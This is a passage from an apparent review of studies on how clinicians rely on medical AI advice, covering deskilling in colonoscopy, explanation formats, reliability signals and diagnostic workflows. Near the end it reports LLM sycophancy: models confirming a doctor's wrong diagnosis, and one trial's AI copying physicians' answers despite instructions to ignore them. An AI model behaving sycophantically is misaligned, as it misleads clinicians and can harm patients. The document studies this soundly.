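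In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then a diagnostic case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot, and rated how much it had influenced them.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students who had done badly at first gained the most, no doubt partly because they had the most room to improve. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made their answers more accurate.

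Hayden and colleagues measured the chatbot's effect on students who had heard a lecture. They couldn't measure the lecture's effect because they had no comparison group that hadn't heard it. Their result does suggest why practice needs a debriefing. A student whose answer got worse couldn't tell on her own that anything had gone wrong, so a teacher has to show her the right answer and the point at which she abandoned it.

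Practice on cases where the AI fails is appealing because clinicians who use a good tool will rarely see its errors otherwise. Seeing errors can lower trust, as it did among the radiographers whose trust fell after three examinations with an often mistaken AI. But if every practice case contains an error, clinicians will learn to reject the tool and carry that habit to the wards, where the tool is usually right. The practice set should mix failures with successes and show what distinguishes them, for example that the tool misreads X-rays taken with a portable machine. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues show that people may learn little if they see only a series of outcomes and have to find the pattern unaided.

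The third kind of training gives clinicians feedback on their own reliance on AI. After 100 practice cases, a radiologist might learn that she corrected 5 of her 20 initial mistakes when the AI was right, and kept 9 of her 10 correct answers when it was wrong. She would then know that she wrongly ignores the AI more often than she wrongly follows it. A colleague with the opposite record would need the opposite advice, so the same lecture could not correct both of them.

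Such feedback may not be enough. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw their own large errors hardly lost any confidence in themselves. A radiologist may likewise dismiss 15 uncorrected mistakes as bad luck or trick cases. Going through those images with her one at a time would make the mistakes harder to dismiss.

A fair trial of any of these methods would assign clinicians to training at random and then give them both right and wrong advice. Testing only their response to wrong advice would make a course that breeds suspicion look like a success. In the earlier example of 200 cases, the clinician who accepted 60% of the AI's valid corrections and resisted 80% of its misleading answers got 162 cases right. Suppose that a course makes her warier, so that she resists 90% of the misleading answers but accepts only half of the corrections:

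115 + 45 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.9 = 160

She now makes half as many errors of overreliance as before, and she is slightly worse at her job.

### Does routine use weaken unaided skill?

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability through regular use of a tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. AI systems help by drawing a box around possible growths on the video. The standard measure of endoscopists' skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a common kind of precancerous growth.

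Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system but still performed some colonoscopies without it. As Sánchez reports, they compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were all experienced, and their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

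This is a large change in a measure that matters for patients, but the study had no comparison group of centres that continued without AI. Something else may have changed over those months, such as the season or the mix of patients. The patients who still had an unaided colonoscopy once AI was available could also have differed from those who had one before. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some of these differences (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss is permanent.

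Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) got a different result in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen endoscopists at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

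| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases, so they found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

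The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly reflects a change in who performed the colonoscopies. The three inexperienced endoscopists who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so they counted for much less in the average. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, the increase almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03). Because these three performed so few colonoscopies in the last phase, the trial also provides very little evidence about them.

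The experienced group is the one to compare with the Polish endoscopists. Its odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The trial is therefore evidence against a large loss, but it doesn't rule one out.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on some patients when they worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once clinicians stop using AI. That would reconcile the results, but it would not much help a hospital that keeps its AI and occasionally has to work without it.

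Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI much. It didn't raise their detection rate, so they had little reason to depend on it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it. The Norwegian measure also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed any loss of skill at finding them. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI was in small adenomas, including those of 5 mm or less.

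In a third study, Okumura and colleagues (2026) followed endoscopists for three years and found no decline in unaided detection after their centre introduced AI. Pedersen and colleagues, summarising the study, note that endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the others didn't change significantly. But three years of ordinary practice could have improved their skills enough to hide some harm caused by the AI. The same problem affects the results for the inexperienced group in Norway, who were still learning.

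These studies make a temporary decline in unaided detection plausible, but they don't prove a permanent one. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. If endoscopists get used to waiting for a box to appear, they may also search less when working without AI, which could explain the decline. These findings all concern spotting growths on video, and diagnostic reasoning may not be affected in the same way.

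### Why lost skill makes AI errors harder to catch

Because AI is sometimes wrong, clinicians need enough skill to notice its errors, and this is often the same skill they now leave to the AI. Losing that skill would matter less if the AI were always available and always right.

If an AI marks 90 of 100 polyps, an endoscopist who finds 80% of the polyps it misses brings the total to 98. If her skill declines and she finds only 60% of them, the total falls to 96. Her contribution has dropped by a quarter and the number of missed polyps has doubled, but her results with the AI have barely changed. A hospital that monitors only AI-assisted work could easily overlook this.

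The usual measures of reliance may also not detect this loss of skill. In the example of 200 cases, the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong in 25. With a relative self-reliance of 0.8, she kept her correct answer in 20 of them. Suppose that, after regular use of the AI, her first judgement is right in only 15 of those 25 cases. If she still keeps her answer in 80% of the 15, her relative self-reliance stays at 0.8, but she now catches 12 errors instead of 20. In the other ten cases, she and the AI are both wrong, and if they give the same wrong answer, nothing prompts her to look again. To detect the loss, a hospital has to measure how often she is right before she sees any advice.

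Clinicians can perform worse while the AI is switched on without having lost any skill. In the eye-tracking experiment, breast-screening readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they saw its prompts than when they read alone. They still had the skill but weren't using it. Changing how they receive the advice might restore their performance within a day, whereas an endoscopist who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like will need practice without the AI.

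## What explanations and reliability signals do

An AI system can add an explanation to its advice, such as a heat map of the area that influenced the result or a paragraph arguing for a diagnosis. It can also add a reliability signal, which is information about how likely the advice is to be right.

An explanation is meant to give the clinician something to check. If an LLM attributes a patient's confusion to low sodium and the latest sodium result is normal, the doctor can reject that diagnosis without knowing how the LLM works. But a fluent explanation may persuade her even when it is wrong, and one that is accurate in every detail can still support the wrong diagnosis.

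*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, including in wrong recommendations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Novices may know too little to check the explanations.

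An explanation can also raise confidence without improving decisions. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which stayed far below the 76% that the researchers had given as the AI's usual accuracy.

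### Three formats of advice for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, released in 2023, in one of three formats: a bare answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

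One patient was a 59-year-old woman with masses in her liver and a painful mass in an eye that had been blind for years. She had melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step advice gave melanoma as the diagnosis because the long blindness suggested an old eye tumour that had since spread. The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first and didn't include melanoma.

In the table, a radiologist "followed" the advice if her diagnosis matched the AI's. For the ranked list, that means the first diagnosis.

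| Format | AI's accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step gain was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors, which fits the comparison with the ranked list. But radiologists who saw a bare answer followed right and wrong advice almost exactly as often as those who saw the reasoning, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have made them better at telling right advice from wrong.

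A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step. It got 16 of the 20 cases right that way, compared with 15 when it gave only an answer and 13 when it gave a ranked list, counting only the top entry. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning beat those who saw only the answer by 7.2 percentage points. If radiologists follow correct advice 90% of the time, the one extra correct answer could account for up to 4.5 of those points.

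The radiologists also seem to have paid more attention to the diagnosis than to the explanation. When step-by-step advice gave the right diagnosis but a faulty explanation, they followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the explanation was sound. This helped their scores, but if they had been checking the reasoning, they would probably have followed the faulty explanations less often.

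Spitzer and colleagues tested in two ways whether the format mattered apart from the AI's accuracy, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did best. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where the AI's output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They note that this second test leaves out cases where AI support may have mattered more.

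The 80.0% for the ranked list is harder to dismiss. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The list's errors may also have been more plausible, since metastatic carcinoma is close to the correct diagnosis for a melanoma that has spread. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

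GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning. The step-by-step group rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, or nearly three of the four. If the group had replaced all of these with the right diagnosis, it would have outperformed GPT-4. It scored lower, so at most about half of those rejections can have led to the right diagnosis. In practice, a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one can still order another test.

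### Four displays and two orders in dermatology

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested lay people as well as professionals. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. In the preprint, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph alone, and could give up to three diagnoses per image. Everyone judged 12 images, and the AI was right on about 80% of them.

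Each participant saw one of four displays: the AI's prediction with its confidence level, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by an LLM, GPT-4V. The researchers had trained their own image models to make the predictions, and GPT-4V only wrote a justification for whatever diagnosis it received. When the image model misclassified a mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote a justification for melanoma, for example that the two halves of the mole didn't match.

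The lay participants' accuracy changed as follows once they saw the AI's advice:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Compared with the plain prediction, the LLM explanation added 4.8 points in the first case and cost 6.5 in the second. If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, the explanation is better on average when

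4.8 × *p* > 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

which holds when the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases. Here it was right in 83%, so the LLM explanation produced the largest average gain. It did so by making people follow the AI more in general, which is the opposite of calibrated trust. With a less accurate AI, the same explanation would have been the worst of the four.

The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the plain prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with the LLM explanation (17.7). Zewe (2026) writes in the MIT News report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best when given only the prediction. But the 8.1-point difference between the plain prediction and the LLM explanation could easily be chance (p = 0.268). The plain prediction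 also came with a confidence level, so its advantage, if real, might be due to that reliability signal.

Xu and colleagues also found that wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which they attribute to clinical expertise. But physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without lowering her score.

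The same problem affects their measure of deference. They call participants deferential if they got no image right when the AI was wrong. Each physician saw about 2.5 such images. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of them wrong about 74% of the time:

(1 − 0.115)^2.5 ≈ 0.74

Medical students were more often deferential than physicians by this measure, which Xu and colleagues take as further evidence that expertise protects against deference. It may, but students know less about skin disease and would also get more of those images wrong without AI.

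One clear benefit of the LLM explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08. A physician who knows which of her diagnoses are more likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist, even if she makes as many mistakes as before.

The experiment also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In half of the conditions (human-first), they committed to an answer before seeing it. In the others (AI-first), they answered with the advice on the screen and then reconsidered with it hidden. Among physicians who saw LLM explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher in the AI-first condition. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu describes this as particularly strong deference.

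The floor on accuracy can't explain that difference, because it applies to both orders. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so 19 percentage points is about four people. By the end, average accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two orders for physicians or lay people. The result fits the idea that clinicians anchor on the advice they see first, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

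### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Spitzer and colleagues favour detailed reasoning, while the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study gained least from it. The participants in the two studies differed greatly in skill. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of experience and were working in their own specialty, whereas the primary care physicians averaged six years and were working in dermatology, outside theirs.

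The radiologists also had more information to check the explanations against. If an explanation said that the patient had been blind in one eye for years, they could look for that in the case description. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, and whether a border is irregular is partly a judgement. If an explanation draws attention to a feature that the physician can't assess well, it may persuade them more than its evidence justifies.

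The most important difference is probably what the researchers varied. Xu and colleagues kept the diagnosis the same and changed only the display. Spitzer and colleagues changed the instructions to GPT-4, which changed both its explanation and its diagnosis. Their result is useful for a hospital choosing how to prompt an LLM, since the hospital also wants more accurate answers, but it is much weaker evidence that reading the explanation helps radiologists judge the answer.

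The conflict is weaker once the AI's accuracy is taken into account. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in physicians' accuracy between the LLM explanation and the plain prediction. In one of Spitzer and colleagues' two checks, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over a bare answer, but in the other it had no significant advantage. Both studies used versions of GPT-4, and newer models may write explanations that are more useful, or more persuasive without being more useful.

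### How clinicians check an explanation

An explanation is more useful to a clinician when it lets her look at the underlying data. AICare, the tool described in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, estimates a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year or a pregnant woman's risk of giving birth early. It plots the risk over past visits, lists the factors behind the estimate, and adds a summary written by an LLM. The clinician can hover over any visit to see the test results from that day.

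Each of the 16 clinicians assessed five patients with AICare and five without it. Screen recordings of 12 of them show how they used it:

| Average per clinician | Nine seniors | Three juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering over points on the risk curve | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| Comparing past trends with current values | 1.69 | 0.40 |
| Paging through the list of risk factors | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| Seconds per case with AICare | 132 | 75 |
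| Seconds per case without AICare | 114 | 111 |

The seniors treated the AI's estimate as a claim to test. One chief physician distrusted the system after it gave weight to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, contrary to what she knew. Another noticed that the LLM's summary had flagged a digestive disease although the value in the record was zero. In both cases the explanation let the physician see a possible error that a risk score alone would not have shown. Juniors tended to start their own analysis from the display. One resident said he looked first at the overall curve to judge the patient's risk for the coming year.

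Checking the explanation can also give clinicians good reasons to change their minds. An attending physician who usually watched albumin and potassium said that the AI's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone had "opened up my thinking". She said that such a discrepancy would lead her to consult the literature.

It's less clear that the checking led to better decisions. Among eight participants at one hospital, the five seniors were right 56% of the time without AICare and 80% with it, while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%. The juniors' drop was two answers out of 15, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Across all 16 clinicians, confidence rose significantly, from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. They may have been more confident because they had verified the estimate, but a display that merely looked convincing would have the same effect.

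### A traffic light from three other models

Few doctors have time to check every explanation, so a signal that flags the doubtful ones could be more useful. Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier planted errors in LLM advice, tested such a signal in a 2026 trial. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, each diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors.

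The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test) and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was averaged across three LLMs from different model families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

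That gain is about half of the 14-point loss that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models, so the comparison is rough. If the whole gain came from the three flawed vignettes, scores on those rose by about 15 points. The gain on those vignettes could have been larger if bad ratings led physicians to reject some sound recommendations.

The planted errors were probably easier for the light to flag than real ones would be. The researchers inserted mistakes that ChatGPT-5.1 hadn't made, and other capable LLMs may well detect those. Real errors are more likely in cases that are hard for all LLMs. Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of approving a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor sees a green light when all three approve it. That will happen 2.7% of the time if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but 30% of the time if they all fail on the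 same cases.

A wrong green light can be worse than no light, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop checking. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a doctor without a light catches five of the errors. With a light, she accepts every green answer and catches 90% of the errors marked red. The number of errors she misses is then

10 × (1 − 0.9 × share of errors marked red)

If the light marks eight of the ten errors, she misses 2.8, a clear improvement. If it marks only four, she misses 6.4, more than she did without it. The light has to mark at least 56% of the errors to keep her from missing more than before.

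Wrong red lights can cause errors too. Suppose the better light also marks nine of the 90 right answers red, and the physician replaces three of those with wrong answers. She then makes 5.8 errors in total, compared with five before the hospital installed the light. A trial of such a signal therefore needs enough wrong green lights and wrong red lights to measure how physicians respond to each.

### Accuracy overall and accuracy on similar cases

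The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial saw an overall accuracy figure and a case-specific signal together, so the trial can't separate their effects. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve participants' decisions, but telling them how it had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one did. This helped most when the AI was confident but wrong.

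The article applies these findings to physicians, but its abstract doesn't identify the 272 participants as clinicians. There is still good reason to expect similar results on a ward, because an overall figure is the same for every patient. It can help a doctor decide how much to rely on the tool in general, but not which answers to doubt.

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of ordinary X-rays and 50% of those from a portable machine, and a radiologist is right on 75% of both. Out of 80 ordinary and 20 portable X-rays, the AI gets 86 right. A radiologist who knows only the overall figure of 86% has no better policy than to follow the AI every time. If she knows the two separate figures, she can follow it on the ordinary X-rays and trust herself on the portable ones:

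80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.75 = 91

The dermatologists who rejected nine out of ten of their AI's corrections knew only that it was 80% accurate overall.

Accuracy on similar cases is harder to supply. Someone has to decide what counts as similar, and a stricter definition leaves fewer cases. If the AI was right in eight of ten similar cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. Showing only "80%" would hide this uncertainty, so the display should also give the number of cases.

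Participants in the study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study likewise rated the formats as about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats. A hospital that chooses a display by asking clinicians which they find most helpful could easily pick one that leads to less accurate decisions.

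### Confidence, abstention and agreement

An LLM usually comes without a traffic-light reliability signal or a record of similar cases, so the doctor has only its wording to go by. Xu told Columbia DBMI that generative AI is largely optimised to give a coherent response every time, and that its fluency can hide uncertainty. An LLM's tone also depends partly on its instructions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V's explanations sound more confident. If every answer sounds equally sure, the tone, like an overall accuracy figure, doesn't help the doctor tell which answers to doubt.

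An LLM's stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate. About 90% of the diagnoses given with 90% confidence should be right, and a hospital can test this on old cases. Asking the same question several times is a rougher check. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that LLMs may reach inconsistent conclusions about the same medical question, even in rapid succession, and advises clinicians to ask again or to consult more than one model. Doctors have good reason to doubt answers that differ, but agreement is less informative because a model can repeat the same mistake.

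Xu would like a health AI to be able to say, "You should not rely heavily on this answer." A stricter version is abstention, in which the model gives no answer when it is too uncertain. Suppose an LLM would get 80 of 100 cases right, but it abstains on 20, including 12 it would have got wrong. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, because it gets 72 of the 80 cases it answers right.

Abstention helps patients when the doctor does better than the LLM would have on the 20 cases it declines. The LLM would have got eight of them right, so the total rises from 80 to 86 if she gets 14 right on her own, but stays at 80 if she gets only eight. For a rare disease that neither knows well, abstention may only help if it prompts her to call a specialist.

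An LLM can also give way to the doctor when she is wrong, which is a form of sycophancy. She might type that she suspects pneumonia and ask whether the LLM agrees, when the patient actually has a clot in the lung. If the LLM tends to confirm whatever she suggests, its agreement is worth little. Suppose she is right 70% of the time, and the LLM agrees with 98% of her right suggestions. If it also agrees with half of her wrong ones, the probability that she is right after it agrees is

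0.7 × 0.98 ÷ (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

If it agreed with only a tenth of her wrong suggestions, the probability would be 0.96. A doctor who doesn't know about this tendency will give its agreement too much weight, and may cancel a scan that would have found the clot. The two reliance ratios would not capture this false reassurance.

To test whether a doctor's suggestion sways an LLM, researchers can give it the same case with no suggestion, with the right diagnosis, and with a plausible wrong one. If its accuracy drops sharply with the wrong diagnosis, the suggestion is influencing its answer. Until a hospital has such results for the model it uses, a doctor who wants a second opinion should describe the findings without mentioning the diagnosis she suspects.

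## Who reads first, and when to divide the work

A hospital can change how clinicians use an AI's advice without changing the advice or its display. It can show the advice before or after they form their own view, show it only when it contradicts them, or let the AI handle some cases with less human attention. The order may well matter. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, physicians seemed to defer more to LLM explanations when they saw the AI's advice first, though the groups were small.

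### Four workflows

In an AI-first workflow, the software analyses the case, and the clinician reads its advice before she looks at the evidence and decides. This protects her against forgetting a diagnosis, and it saves time because she starts from a draft. The workflow fails when the advice is wrong and she anchors on it, or when she stops searching because the AI marked nothing.

In a human-first workflow, the clinician examines the case, records an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes her answer. The advice can't influence her first reading, and she keeps practising the skill she needs to catch the AI's errors. Jurors may also judge a radiologist less harshly if she read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The workflow requires time for a full unaided reading and for comparing the two answers, and it fails when the clinician clings to her first answer.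 In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists working in this order corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors, so more than half remained.

An AI can also act as a second reader. The clinician commits to an answer, and the software alerts her only if its own answer differs. In the earlier example of 200 cases, she would get 70 alerts instead of 200 pieces of advice. This catches slips with little effort and is less likely to cause alert fatigue. But she gets no alert in the 15 cases where she and the software are both wrong, and she may take that as confirmation. She also has to record her answer in a form that the software can compare with its own.

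The last option is to have the software divide the cases. Some go to the AI alone, or to one clinician instead of two, while the rest get full attention. This saves clinicians' time for the patients who need it most. It fails when the sorting is wrong, because a sick patient whose case is classed as easy gets little or no human scrutiny.

To compare the time costs, suppose a clinician needs five minutes to read a case alone, four with the advice already on the screen, and one to compare her finished answer with the AI's:

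| Workflow | Calculation for 100 cases | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| AI-first | 100 × 4 | 400 |
| Human-first | 100 × 5 + 100 × 1 | 600 |
| Second reader, 35 disagreements | 100 × 5 + 35 × 1 | 535 |
| Division, 60 cases to the AI alone | 40 × 5 | 200 |

The AI-first saving depends on her doing less than a full reading. If she checks everything as thoroughly as she would alone, it disappears.

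### A trial of AI-first and human-first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two workflows in 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. It gave its own diagnoses and next steps, then compared them with the physician's and criticised both.

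The 27 physicians in the AI-first group could use the AI from the start. The 43 in the human-first group first answered with conventional resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted their answers into the system, read its response, and either revised or kept their answers. Their first answers served as the baseline for work without AI. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

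| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | |
| Human-first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI-first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the abstract) | |

Both workflows beat conventional resources. The 3-point difference between them could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

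That favours AI-first, but only for an AI that is usually right. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored higher than physicians without it, so following it more would tend to raise physicians' scores. The trial can't show which order protects them better when the advice is wrong. The advice sometimes did harm in the human-first group, where scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physician saw the AI's response and rose in 52.

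In the human-first group, the AI also seems to have copied some of the physicians' answers, a problem separate from clinicians' stubbornness. It received those answers along with the vignette, with instructions to disregard them. In a later check of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of human-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. Such copying is a form of the sycophancy described earlier. Software can avoid it by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, and hiding the result until she has committed to an answer.

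### Why early suggestions can help general practitioners

Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, found a benefit from giving suggestions early, although the usual argument for having the clinician read first is that early advice biases them. In the study, 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The GPs saw some background and the reason for the visit, then had to ask for everything else, including symptoms, examination findings and test results.

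One group worked without support. A second saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. A third gave a diagnosis first, then saw which other diagnoses their questions had not yet ruled out, and could ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

| Support | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Late list | 65% |
| Early list | 69% |

Only the early list produced a statistically significant improvement over no support. It didn't measurably lengthen the consultation or change how many questions GPs asked. Kostopoulou and colleagues' explanation is that doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds, and these determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A GP who never thinks of ovarian cancer may diagnose irritable bowel syndrome without asking the questions that would have distinguished the two.

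This is less of a problem when a radiologist reads a scan or a physician reads a complete vignette, because the evidence has already been collected. Early suggestions should help most when the doctor still has to decide what evidence to collect.

The list also gave GPs little to anchor on. It contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, so it reminded them of possibilities without favouring any. An LLM that opens with "this is probably irritable bowel syndrome" gives the GP a specific diagnosis to anchor on. The trial therefore narrows the case for human-first to advice that proposes an answer. A clinic could show an unranked list before the consultation and the AI's leading diagnosis only after the GP has given hers. Neither trial tested that combination.

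The experiment favored the early list because the right diagnosis was always on it. Suppose a real list omits the right diagnosis for 20% of patients. The 6-point gain for the other 80% would then average 4.8 points over all patients. If the list lowered accuracy by more than 24 points among the patients whose diagnosis it omitted, the loss would outweigh the gain.

Broader evidence also favours showing advice early. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI and found, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when clinician and AI worked in sequence. Here too, the higher average may partly reflect clinicians following a good AI more often.

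### Making clinicians think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes the user think before accepting advice. The software might withhold its answer until the clinician has entered hers, impose a short wait, or ask her to name one finding that counts against the advice. Human-first is a form of forcing. Everett and colleagues added another by making physicians state whether they were revising or keeping their answers, and Kostopoulou and colleagues kept the early list on the screen for at least 20 seconds. Neither trial included a group that received the same advice without the forced step, so the effect of the step itself is unknown.

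Clinicians understandably dislike such steps. Most advice from a good tool is right, so the extra work usually changes nothing. It can also feel like an accusation of carelessness. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 physicians in the human-first group departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by pasting in the vignette without their own answers. Everyone in the AI-first group followed its simpler instructions. The participants were paid volunteers, and a member of the research team was present throughout, so clinicians on a busy ward would probably skip steps more often.

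Without those six, the human-first group took 92 seconds longer per case than the AI-first group. For a doctor with 30 such cases a day, that adds up to 46 minutes.

The dislike isn't universal. In the same trial, 98% of the human-first group said they enjoyed working with the tool, about the same as in the AI-first group. However, people who volunteer for an AI study probably like AI more than most. If consultation is left entirely to doctors, they may rarely use the tool. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial of an older diagnostic program in which junior doctors sought and examined its advice only about 2% of the time.

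A compromise is to require the extra thought only when it is likely to matter, such as when the clinician and the AI disagree or a reliability signal is poor. A doctor who has to justify every acceptance of the AI's advice will probably learn to type "agree" without reconsidering the case. She is more likely to reconsider it if she has to justify her acceptance for only one patient in ten.

### When checking makes decisions worse

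All this assumes that a clinician's scrutiny improves the result, but as shown earlier, her overrides lower accuracy when the AI is more accurate than she is and she can't tell its errors from its successes. Emanuel and colleagues made this argument in *JAMA* in August 2026. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that they expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some clinical workflows by 2030 and think human review will often worsen its results. Two of the four authors have a stake in the answer, since Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. That is a reason to check their evidence, which comes largely from other people's studies.

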